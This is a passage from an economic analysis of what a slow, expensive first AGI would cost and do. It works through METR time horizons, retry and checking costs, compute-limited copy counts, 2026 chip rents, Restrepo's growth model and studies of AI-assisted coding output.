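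The fitting method also has a known bias. METR's curve assumes that agents almost never fail very easy tasks. They sometimes do, and fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Errors in the human times also lower the 80% horizon. METR estimates that about 80% of its expert guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the truth. It estimates that correcting for such errors might raise 80% horizons by around 20%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.

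The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, points out that "80% success" can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a task picked at random. Both meanings give the same horizon at 50% success, but at 80% the horizon for a random task is shorter because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. The shorter horizon applies to a buyer who can't tell in advance which jobs are hard.

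### When retries don't help

The (a + c)/p formula assumes that attempts at a task are independent and have the same chance of success, which METR's data contradict. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's time horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models. Zhao reports that they found that 83% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

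Suppose the example system had the same pattern on 8-hour tasks, always solving a third of them, never solving another third, and having a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest. Its overall success rate would still be 50%. After one failure, though, the chance is two in three that the task is one the system never solves, so a second attempt works only one time in six. At $2,500 per attempt, that comes to $15,000 per additional result. Allowing up to two attempts per task raises the average cost of an accepted result from $5,000 to about $6,430 and still leaves 42% of the tasks undone, including the third that no number of attempts would solve.

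In that situation, it makes sense to try once and then give the task to a person, add a hint, or switch to a different AI model that might not share the weakness. Knowing beforehand which tasks the system always solves would help even more. Those tasks would cost $2,500 each, including the check. That is the lowest cost the example system can reach on an 8-hour task, and it is still three times the human's cost.

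The example system still has independent retries in the later steps, because it counts as AGI only if second attempts have a fair chance of succeeding. This makes $5,000 a favourable estimate, and a real system whose retries failed as often as GPT-5's would cost more.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Splitting a half-hour job into 5-minute pieces would therefore improve reliability much less than the half-life model implies.

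### Missed errors and human help

Checkers also make mistakes. Suppose the example system's checker lets through a fifth of the bad results on 8-hour tasks. Out of every ten attempts, five are good, one is bad but accepted, and four are rejected. The cost per accepted result falls to about $4,170, but one accepted result in six is wrong. If each wrong result causes more than $5,000 of damage, this checker is more expensive overall than one that catches every bad result. A buyer should therefore add the expected damage from missed errors to both the system's cost and the human's before comparing them.

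At present prices, the buyer of the example system has little reason to cut back on checking, though checking becomes a large share of the total cost once the AI is cheap. The two checks behind an accepted 8-hour result cost $200 of the $5,000 total. Even if each check took half as long as the task, the total would rise only to $5,600.

Some work can't rely on retries because the results are too hard to check. According to METR's note on the limits of time horizons, tasks that are both critical and hard to verify may need a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. The example system reaches 98% only on tasks of up to 14 minutes under the half-life model, or about 80 seconds under the Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Nobody knows which model is more accurate, because measuring even a 99% horizon would take around 300 varied tasks at each length, almost all of them free of faults.

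Companies that use agents for long tasks often have someone intervene during the work instead of waiting to check the end product. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers work with coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and estimate how long it would have taken a person. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours had involved at least one human intervention. Those successes came from an agent and a person working together, so they can't be compared with METR's time horizons, which measure agents working alone.

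Help of this kind adds to the cost of an attempt but can raise its chance of success. For the example system, an hour of a professional's time adds $100 to a $2,500 attempt, so it pays for itself if it raises the success rate from 50% to anything above 52%. A costly AGI would therefore probably work under close supervision, at least on long tasks. However, the amount of help may not fall in proportion as reliability improves. METR expects that an AI needing half as many interventions would fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take a person longer.

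### Working speed

The example system works at half human speed but runs day and night, all week. One copy therefore does 168 × ½ = 84 human-hours of work a week, compared with a person's 40. Its lead shrinks on longer tasks because more of its attempts fail. On 1-hour tasks, it produces about 77 accepted results a week to the person's 40. On 8-hour tasks, it makes 10.5 attempts a week and produces about 5 accepted results, the same as the person. These figures assume that the copy starts another task while it waits for a check.

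Each copy's work also takes 10.5 hours a week to check, regardless of task length, so a full-time checker can keep up with fewer than four copies. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though its staff did a great deal of work other than checking.

For urgent work, the time to one good result matters more than the weekly total. A professional who starts an 8-hour task at 9 a.m. and works without a break finishes at 5 p.m. The example system also starts at 9 a.m. but finishes its attempt at 1 a.m., and a checker who arrives at 9 a.m. the next morning finishes the check at 10 a.m. Half of all attempts fail the check and the system has to start again, so the average wait for an accepted result is 49 hours.

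Running copies in parallel can save some of that time, but it costs more. If their failures are independent, two copies have a 75% chance of producing at least one good result by the first morning. The cost per accepted result rises from $5,000 to about $6,600, even if the checker stops at the first good one. Splitting the task reduces both the wait and the cost. With a checker always available, eight 1-hour pieces take about 18.5 hours on average, including retries, compared with 34 hours for the undivided task.

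Extra copies can't make a strictly sequential project go faster than its individual steps allow. If a project has ten 8-hour steps and each needs the accepted result of the one before, a person finishes in two working weeks. One copy of the example system takes about 20 days, even if its checker works through the weekends. This delay would matter far more to a laboratory that runs long experiments one after another, or a legal team that must answer each letter before the next arrives, than to a company with a thousand unrelated documents to review.

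The assumption of half human speed is pessimistic by today's standards. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look fewer things up. A first AGI that relied on very long reasoning or hidden repeated attempts could lose that advantage. If the example system worked at four times human speed for the same $300 per human-hour, an accepted 8-hour result would still cost $5,000, but each attempt would take 2 hours. The system could then do most of the urgent and sequential work for a buyer willing to pay more than six times the human price.

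## Count the workers the available compute can run

The number of worker-years, at 2,000 hours each, follows from the yearly compute budget, B, and the hourly cost, h:

worker-years = B / (h × 2,000)

For the example system, B is $20 billion and h is $300. A worker-year costs $600,000, so the budget covers about 33,000 worker-years. Each copy works at half human speed but runs all 8,760 hours of the year, so it does 2.19 worker-years of work. About 15,200 copies can therefore supply the full amount. The same $20 billion would employ 100,000 human professionals.

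| Hourly cost | Worker-years | Copies at half human speed |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 33,000 | 15,200 |
| $100 | 100,000 | 45,700 |
| $30 | 333,000 | 152,000 |
| $3 | 3.3 million | 1.5 million |

The world has about 30 million software engineers, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The developer could add the equivalent of one worker for every 900 engineers at $300 an hour, or one for every nine at $3 an hour.

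These figures include failed attempts. On 8-hour tasks, the 33,000 worker-years of attempts yield about 16,700 worker-years of accepted results. Checking takes an eighth of each task's human time, so the developer or its customers would also need about 4,200 full-time checkers, more than twice the developer's research staff. On 40-hour tasks, the half-life model gives a success rate of one in 32. The copies would then produce about 1,000 worker-years of accepted results in total, and the checkers could get more done by doing the tasks themselves. METR's softer curve gives about 5,600 worker-years, not much more than the checking takes.

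The formula also assumes that the chips are never idle and never used for training or experiments. Demand tends to be highest during working hours. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has cut its customers' quotas at peak times and encouraged them to use its models at other times. If the example system had work to do only during a 40-hour week, the same chips would supply about 7,900 worker-years.

### Longer thinking means fewer copies

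In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a model could then run millions of copies of it. If a developer instead reached the same ability by having the model use 100 times as much inference compute on each task, the chips could handle only 1% as many tasks at once, so the model would have much less effect on the world when it was released.

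Ord applied similar reasoning to the price. If past trends held, the first human-level systems would cost far less than human labour. Their owner could make a large profit and use it to rent more chips, run more copies and earn still more. But each tenfold increase in inference compute can raise the running cost by up to ten times. After two such increases, a system that would have cost $3 an hour could cost $300, the difference between the bottom and top rows of the table. At that price, there would be no profit to pay for more copies.

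Ord saw some benefit in this, because researchers could study the safety of a human-level system, and world leaders could see it demonstrated, before it had transformed anything. He admitted that "human-level" is imprecise, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. But one can still ask, for each job, whether the first system to do it better than a person costs more or less than that person's wage.

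The 1% figure depends on what the comparison holds fixed, though the reduction is large in each case considered here. By Ord's rule of thumb, 100 times the inference compute improves performance about as much as 25 times the training compute. A model trained with 25 times the compute would have about five times as many parameters, so each copy would need about five times as much compute to run. On a fixed stock of chips, the developer could run a fifth as many copies as before after scaling up training, and a hundredth as many after scaling up inference. Scaling up inference would therefore leave it with 5% as many copies as scaling up training. However, a training run 25 times as large also needs 25 times as many chips to finish in the same time, and those chips can run copies afterwards. If they are counted, the figure falls to 0.2%.

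Ord restated the argument, with several qualifications, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He suggests in a footnote that the extra inference might make each copy slower instead of reducing the number of copies. An AGI that relied on long reasoning could then be slower than a person, whereas Amodei expected 10 to 100 times human speed. Whether the copies are slower or fewer, the chips do the same amount of human-equivalent work each day.

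Worker-years are therefore a better measure than copies. A system running a million copies at ten times human speed would have 66 times as many copies as the example system, but it would do about 44 million worker-years of work a year, over 1,300 times as much.

The GovAI report also says that the gains from inference often level off after a few tenfold increases. This limits how expensive a first AGI could be, because a developer whose model falls far short of general ability can't close the gap by paying for more inference. The essay had also mentioned such limits, but put more weight on how quickly developers were overcoming them. Ord adds that a high running cost is little obstacle to someone who needs only a few tasks done, such as a thief who steals a model to get information about biological weapons. The number of copies matters mainly for effects that need a lot of work, which include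 most economic effects.

### Davidson's case for abundant copies

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy distinguishes performing a task, which takes only one copy of an AI, from automating it, which takes enough copies to replace everyone now doing it. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from changing their software and workflows to use it, and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. The example system may count as AGI, but it can supply only 33,000 worker-years of labour a year to the whole economy, far too few to automate all cognitive tasks.

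Davidson nevertheless expected compute for running AI to be plentiful. His best guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ operations to train and 10¹⁶ operations a second to run, using 2020 algorithms. Running one copy for a working year of 2,000 hours (7.2 million seconds) would then take about 7 × 10²² operations. Training would therefore take about 10¹³ times as much computation as a year of one copy's work.

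If training lasts 10 million seconds, or nearly four months, the hardware must perform 10²⁹ operations a second. That is enough to run 10¹³ copies, matching the report's figure of about 10 trillion. With so many copies available, checking whether there was enough compute to replace everyone usually changed Davidson's takeoff times by less than a year.

Davidson also considered the trade that worried Ord, and it made him expect AGI sooner. In one of his examples, a developer stops training at 10³⁴ operations, a hundredth of what AGI requires. Its hardware could run 100 billion full AGIs. The developer instead uses that compute to let the weaker model think for much longer, and gets the output of a billion AGIs. Ord also divides the number of copies by about 100, but he starts from millions and ends with tens of thousands.

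The main disagreement is therefore about how much computation it takes to train AGI compared with running it. Davidson called his training estimate highly uncertain, and Open Philanthropy's summary includes an exception for training that takes less than 10²⁸ operations, in which case there may be too few copies to speed up research much. At 10²⁸ operations, the same arithmetic gives 100,000 copies, or 1,000 if each copy takes 100 times as much computation to run.

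For comparison, Ord estimates that the post-training of xAI's Grok 4 used about 10²⁶ operations, though each achieved more than an operation in 2020 because algorithms have improved. AGI is more likely to be scarce if it arrives soon, after a training run not much larger than today's. Running Davidson's trillions of copies would require far more computing power than exists now.

### How many copies today's chips could run

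The number of copies ultimately depends on the number of chips. Nvidia's B200, from its recent Blackwell generation, rented for roughly $5 an hour in early 2026. At that price, $20 billion rents about 457,000 of them for a year. The example system costs $150 an hour to run, so if all of that is chip rent, each copy uses 30 chips.

Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips, the two main Blackwell types, existed at the end of 2025 and provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran the example system, and each did the work of a B200, they would support about 113,000 copies, which would do about 250,000 worker-years of work. That is less than 1% of the world's software engineers.

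Existing models need far less hardware. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens those Blackwell chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters. It calculated how long the chips take to do the arithmetic and to move data from memory, assumed that the slower of the two sets the pace, and adjusted the result to match 111 real runs. It found that the chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, enough for 14 million to 570 million simultaneous users at 35 tokens a second each.

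The range is so wide because the model has to reread data stored in memory about all the earlier text each time it writes a token. The high figure assumes requests of 8,000 tokens, and the low one assumes 128,000. An AI that has spent hours on one task has a long history to reread, so the low figure is the better guide for an AGI worker. At 128,000 tokens, each user of Kimi K2.6 occupies about a quarter of a chip. The example system uses 30 chips per copy, about 125 times as many, which is close to the 100-fold increase in Ord's argument.

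The stock of chips also grows quickly. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes a newer Epoch AI estimate of the world's capacity to run AI agents that work with long histories. That capacity rose 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw computing speed rose only 2.6-fold, because newer chips handle memory much better. By this estimate, a GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as Nvidia's older H200. These figures are theoretical, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 managed about half the calculated rate. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, since Nvidia's next platform improves on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

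### Scarcity can make a cheap system expensive

When chips are scarce, the number of workers can determine the hourly cost, as well as the other way round. New data centres take years to build, so in the short run buyers compete for a fixed number of copies.

Suppose better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to run each copy of the example system from 30 to 0.3. At $5 per chip-hour, an hour of human-equivalent work would cost $3, and the developer's chips could supply 3.3 million worker-years. If employers wanted more than that at $3, they would bid the price up until enough of them dropped out. With strong enough demand, the price could approach the $100 that a person costs, less an allowance for checking and failures. A chip-hour would then be worth up to $167, and most of the gain would go to whoever controlled the chips.

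If a system is cheap to run, scarcity can raise its price to about the human wage. The price won't go above that wage if people are available who can do the work equally well, because buyers would hire them instead. It could go higher where buyers will pay extra for speed, or where too few people have the skill.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people used was growing about tenfold. At those rates, demand would almost triple relative to supply each year if prices stayed the same. Epoch AI expected tokens from large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones. But the token counts don't show which models people were using, and falling prices had encouraged some of the growth. Existing chips could still have served all the world's traffic with a model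 like Kimi K2.6, except at the longest context lengths.

### Chip rents in 2026

Rents rose in 2026, even for old chips, which normally lose value as better ones appear. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that the price of Nvidia computing time had risen about 48% in recent months. OpenAI had scaled back its video generator, Sora, to free compute for its main services. Another Russian report, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), gives prices from the data firm Silicon Data. Between January and August, the hourly rent for Nvidia's H100, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, rose from just under $2 to nearly $3. The rent for the B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80.

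Rents clearly rose in these months, but price trackers disagree about how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from Ornn, another price tracker, in which B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H100 rents 35%. Silicon Data's figures show a much smaller rise for the B200 and a somewhat larger one for the H100. Ornn's data is from a later date, which may explain part of the gap for the B200. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily chip rents in December, says that prices are hard to compare because they vary with the chip, the provider and the contract.

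Cloud companies also tightened their terms, demanding multiyear contracts with as much as 30% paid upfront, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year.

If the example system's developer had to rent chips at prices 60% higher, its hourly cost would rise from $300 to $480, and $20 billion would buy about 20,800 worker-years instead of 33,000. A developer that owned its chips, or had fixed its rent for several years, could still run all 15,200 copies, but it would give up more money by not renting the chips to someone else.

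Higher chip rents don't necessarily make AI work more expensive, since each chip may do more of it. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). She also said rents for the B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Providers may have been getting more tokens from each chip, selling smaller models or accepting lower profits. Only getting more tokens from each chip would make a given AGI cheaper to run. Nvidia has an interest in showing strong demand for its chips.

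The supply of compute was slow to respond. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that local opposition blocked 45 American data centre projects in the second quarter of 2026. While their largest sites were under construction, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for existing ones of 20 to 30 megawatts. Small sites are enough for inference because copies of a model can run in different places, while a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips. A developer with a scarce AGI could therefore use chips in many locations, including sites unsuitable for training it.

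### Spare servers in December

By the end of the year, some companies had more compute than they wanted. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that AI start-ups were quietly looking for other firms to take their surplus servers. *周末鬼故事多一則？*, a fuller account in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported that prices for multiyear contracts had dropped sharply. The blog post *The Pump Before the Dump* (josiahwaters, 2026) relays a second-hand report that SpaceX had cut its Blackwell rents by up to 35%.

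The shortage may have continued even though some servers were spare. Companies had signed contracts for more compute than they needed for fear of running short, so some had idle chips while others waited. Large firms had been passing capacity on to others for months. In July, The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* described Meta's plan to sell spare compute and put SpaceX's rental deal with Anthropic at $1.25 billion a month. That is $15 billion a year, three quarters of the example developer's budget.

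聯合新聞網 also cites a TechCrunch report that the main rental price indexes had stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the chips were badly distributed rather than unwanted. But those indexes mostly cover smaller cloud companies and miss much of the market. TechCrunch also reported that total spending on AI had stalled, partly because customers hadn't increased their use enough to make up for lower token prices. If that continues, demand may exceed supply by less than Epoch AI's figures implied in May.

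If rents fell by 35%, the example system's hourly cost would drop to $195, and $20 billion would buy about 51,000 worker-years. But for the system to match a person's cost of $800 for an accepted 8-hour result, after failures and checking, the rent would have to fall much further, from $5 per chip-hour to about 63 cents. At 2026 rents, other customers would outbid almost anyone who wanted to use the chips for such work. The developer could run the 33,000 worker-years, but it would therefore find buyers for all of them only if some customers had work worth far more than a professional's wage.

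## Estimate the effect on output, wages and jobs

Some customers do have work worth that much. A buyer gains from using an AI system if an accepted result costs less than it is worth, and also less than getting it from a person:

(a + c) / p < min(V, H)

As before, a is the cost of an attempt, c is the cost of checking it and p is the success rate. V is the value of the result to the buyer. H is the full cost to the buyer of having a person do the work, including recruitment and any losses while the buyer waits.

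On 1-hour tasks, the example system's accepted results cost $341 each. A buyer who can find a suitable professional for $100 an hour will hire that person, even if the work is worth $10,000 an hour. The system's customers are therefore people who can't get the work done for close to the usual rate.

### Who pays for expensive AI labour

One reason to pay for the AI is that expertise is scarce. Suppose a specialist charges w dollars an hour and nobody cheaper can judge the AI's work. An 8-hour task then costs (2,400 + w)/0.5 with the AI and 8w without it, so the AI is cheaper only if w is above $800. On 1-hour tasks the break-even rate is $379. A client whose lawyer charges $500 an hour would save money by giving the AI short pieces of research, but not by giving it a day's work as a single task. Few people earn $379 an hour (about $760,000 a year), so employers would rarely gain by replacing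 their own staff.

A sudden surge of work can also justify the AI's price. If a temporary worker costs $10,000 to recruit and train and is then paid $100 an hour, the total cost is $600 an hour for a 20-hour job and $150 an hour for a 200-hour job. The AI is cheaper for jobs of up to about 41 hours, or roughly one working week.

Some buyers lose money for every hour they wait. The example system works at half human speed, so it helps them only when no suitable person is available. Suppose a production line stops at 6 p.m., and an engineer who could diagnose the fault in an hour arrives at 9 the next morning. The system would produce an accepted diagnosis at about 8:20 p.m. on average, if someone on the night shift can check it. If the stoppage costs $1,000 an hour, the earlier diagnosis saves over $13,000 for an average bill of $341.

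Most professional work fits none of these cases. The system doesn't compete with a $100-an-hour accountant or programmer until its hourly cost falls to about $79 on 1-hour tasks, or $37.50 on 8-hour tasks that aren't split into smaller ones. Until then, these workers' main competition comes from cheaper, less capable AI.

### Output in the first year

Suppose the developer sells half its compute to customers at cost and keeps the other half for research, an assumption examined in a later step. The customers' half, $10 billion of compute, is enough for 33 million hours of attempted work. If each task would take a person an hour, 92% of attempts succeed, which gives about 31 million accepted hours. At an average value of $400 an hour, this work is worth about $12 billion, or about 0.04% of annual US output of roughly $31 trillion.

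The net gain is smaller because compute and checking cost about $10.4 billion, which leaves customers about $1.8 billion better off. If other firms would have rented the same chips for $10 billion and used them for work worth about that much, the AGI adds only the $1.8 billion, or 0.006% of US output.

| | At $300 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per accepted hour | $341 | $17 |
| Accepted hours | 31 million | 3.1 billion |
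| Value per hour | $400 | $100 at most |
| Total value | $12 billion | $300 billion at most |
| Share of US output | 0.04% | 1% at most |
| Full-time checkers | 2,100 | 208,000 |

If the system costs a hundredth as much to run, the same compute does 100 times as much work, but the total value of that work rises at most 25-fold because buyers have only a limited number of urgent or highly specialised jobs. After those, the system does work that a professional would do for $100 an hour, so each hour of that work is worth at most $100.

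Even $100 an hour is too high a value for most of the 3.1 billion hours. Buyers would give the system their most valuable ordinary work first and continue until an extra hour was worth the $17 it cost. If the value fell in a straight line from $100 to $17, the hours would be worth about $180 billion in total, or 0.6% of US output. Checking the work would cost about $42 billion, four times as much as the compute, so buyers would have good reason to automate the checking next.

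At $300 an hour, the hours of accepted work equal those of about 15,300 full-time workers, or one for every 10,000 people employed in the United States. The net loss of jobs would be smaller, because some of the work would otherwise have gone undone and checking creates about 2,100 jobs. A change of this size would be too small to show up in national wage statistics. At $3 an hour, the system does the work of about 1.5 million people, or 1% of US employment. If much of that work were in one profession, wages in that profession could fall sharply.

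### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

These figures cover one developer in one year. To see what happens as compute accumulates, Restrepo models how an economy divides its compute between different kinds of work. People and computers can both do each kind, and their contributions add up:

X = L + Q/α

X is the amount of one kind of work, L and Q are the human labour and compute that go into it, and α is the compute needed to replicate one unit of human work. For the example system, α is 60 chip-hours per hour of human work, because each copy uses 30 chips and takes two hours to do what a person does in one. Restrepo counts AGI as developed once α is finite for every kind of work, even if it is as high as 60 million chip-hours.

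Restrepo then assumes that the economy combines all kinds of work into output with constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. He calls work a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that work or the value of an extra unit of it. He suggests that examples may include producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, or "accessory" in his July 2025 draft, which means that output can keep growing while both the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit stay bounded. He suggests that crafts, hospitality and design may be like this.

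Restrepo proves that if compute keeps growing, AI eventually works on every bottleneck task, though people may still do some of that work too. If only people did one of these tasks, the fixed supply of their labor would limit the rest of the economy, and moving some compute to that task would raise output.

Supplementary work may stay entirely human. Let A be the extra output from one more unit of compute. Replacing a worker takes α units, which could produce A × α elsewhere. If the worker adds less than that, using compute for the job would reduce total output.

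**Wages.** In the long run, workers whose jobs AI can also do earn A × α, the value of the compute their work saves. If they can do several kinds of work, they move to the one with the highest α. People in supplementary jobs that stay entirely human earn less than A × α, because employers would otherwise automate the work.

For the example system, a chip-hour rents for $5, so A × α is $300. This is a ceiling on wages for the same work, and it is far above the $100 a professional earns. If better algorithms cut α from 60 chip-hours to 0.6, the ceiling would drop to $3 at the old rent. But because chips are scarce, the rent could rise to as much as $167, as in the previous step, and return the ceiling to $100. Wages would fall towards $3 only as more chips came into use and the value of each chip dropped. The effect of AGI on a professional's pay therefore depends on the supply of chips as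 well as on how efficiently the system uses them.

**Growth.** If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + human compute)

Here Q is the economy's total compute, and human compute is the compute needed to replicate the whole workforce. Before AGI, more machines could make each worker more productive, and vice versa. In the long-run formula, compute and labour are instead added together. As Q grows, human compute becomes a negligible part of the total, so output grows at the same rate as compute and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

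In the example, that is still far away when α is high. Replicating 160 million American workers for 2,000 hours each, at 60 chip-hours per hour, would take about 19 trillion chip-hours a year. The 3.4 million Blackwell chips that existed worldwide at the end of 2025 could supply about 30 billion, or 0.16% of that. If the long-run formula already applied, doubling that stock would raise output by about 0.16%. The formula doesn't strictly apply before AI does all bottleneck work, so this figure only gives a sense of scale.

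Restrepo also lets AI do scientific research. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 2, compute growth of 10% a year gives output growth of 15%. Growth is faster than without AI research, but it doesn't rise without limit unless compute growth does.

### While compute is scarce

A slow and costly first AGI corresponds to what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition. The AGI can do the work, but employers automate each task only when the economy has enough compute to make this worthwhile, starting with the tasks that need the least. Wages in the affected occupation fall for a while, and workers move to tasks that need more compute. Their wages may recover as growth elsewhere makes the remaining human work more valuable. Total wages rise throughout, and wages don't drop suddenly in any occupation.

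High running costs for AGI give workers more time to adjust. If compute is plentiful instead, firms automate a task as soon as an algorithm can do it, and employment in that task drops at once. When AI takes over the last task that a group of workers could do, their pay falls abruptly to A × α.

But the smooth path depends on α staying fixed once AGI can do a task, with only the number of chips growing. Developers would try hard to lower α, and if it fell rapidly, the change could still be sudden, though employers would have to find enough chips.

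Restrepo also argues that total wages can't be lower under AGI than they were before it. If they were, workers could leave the AGI economy, set up one without AI and earn their old wages. This argument works only if no inputs besides labour and compute are scarce. Workers who left would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them, though Restrepo expects AGI to increase the supply of such resources. Even where the argument holds, it applies only to total wages, and people in some occupations could still lose a great deal.

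In *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question several of his assumptions. Constant returns may fail if growth runs into a shortage of something like rare earth minerals. People also change what they buy as they get richer, for instance by spending more on healthcare and education, and some want to do creative work for its own sake. Some tasks may have no AI equivalent. For example, spectators watch athletes partly because the athletes are human. Restrepo responds to a similar point about therapists by saying that enough compute could make up for the missing "human touch".

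Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, which is a more serious gap for a costly AGI. Thompson and colleagues point out that investors will pay for chips only if the work they do is profitable. If the cost per task falls slowly, compute could level off and the economy would never reach Restrepo's long run. They cite an analysis of computer vision, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. They also think workers may not gain, because in the past wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

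The model also leaves out failed attempts, checking, and the time that firms need to reorganise. For the example system these are large omissions.

### More code, but few more releases

The calculations so far assume that an accepted hour of AI work is as useful as an hour of a professional's work. Evidence from software, where AI use is most advanced, suggests that much of the extra work doesn't increase output.

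Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, meaning finished versions of a program, rose by only 30%.

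The gain shrinks as code moves towards users:

| Measure | Effect of autocomplete | Effect of interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy, which would inflate estimates of its effect. To test this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if all of that rise were bias, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain.

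They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The two are strong complements, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. If the previous stage produces g times as much as before and human effort stays the same, the multiple at the next stage is

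(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. The formula then gives 1.54 times as many changed files, close to the 1.51 observed. Even an infinite g would give only 1.59. Unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9% once carried through all five later stages. Interactive agents exceed that figure, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The authors describe the model as highly stylised and fitted it to autocomplete alone.

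App store data suggest that users have gained even less. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than earlier groups had, and the share with fewer than 10 ratings grew from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study's data can't show which, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

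This affects the $300 billion estimate much more than the $12 billion one. A customer who pays $341 for an hour of work has presumably made sure the result will be useful. At $17 an hour, customers would order a lot of work that would then sit unused until somebody reviewed it, combined it with other work or found a use for it.

### One company's attempt to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their pull requests within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the main estimate was that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with further use. Developers chose when to start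 and how much to use the tools, so the exact effect remains uncertain.

Human reviewers struggled to keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered much of the rest. The share of changes that the company had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that measure misses many kinds of defect.

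Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests rose about 1.7-fold. If the tool caused all the extra pull requests, each cost about $45, not counting review time. This is very cheap compared with the example system, so the difficulties with review came from the volume of work, not its price.

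A broader estimate is lower still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study that used a classifier to detect AI-written code in 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of the AI's code apparently replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

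### Adoption and young workers

Outside software, many firms still don't use AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share using it rose from 18% to 22% over eight months, with the question unchanged. The survey counts firms, not how much work they give to AI, so a company with one chatbot subscription counts as much as one that has automated half its office work.

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in an August 2026 update that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. Young people's employment also depends on interest rates and on how many people firms hired in earlier years, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

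If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the systems responsible cost much less than a person. Junior staff often do short, well-defined tasks, which today's systems do most cheaply. At $341 an hour, the example system would be a poor substitute for junior staff and would compete first with expensive specialists. A costly AGI could therefore arrive while cheaper systems were still reducing entry-level hiring, and people might blame the AGI for losses it hadn't caused.

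### High cost or slow adoption?

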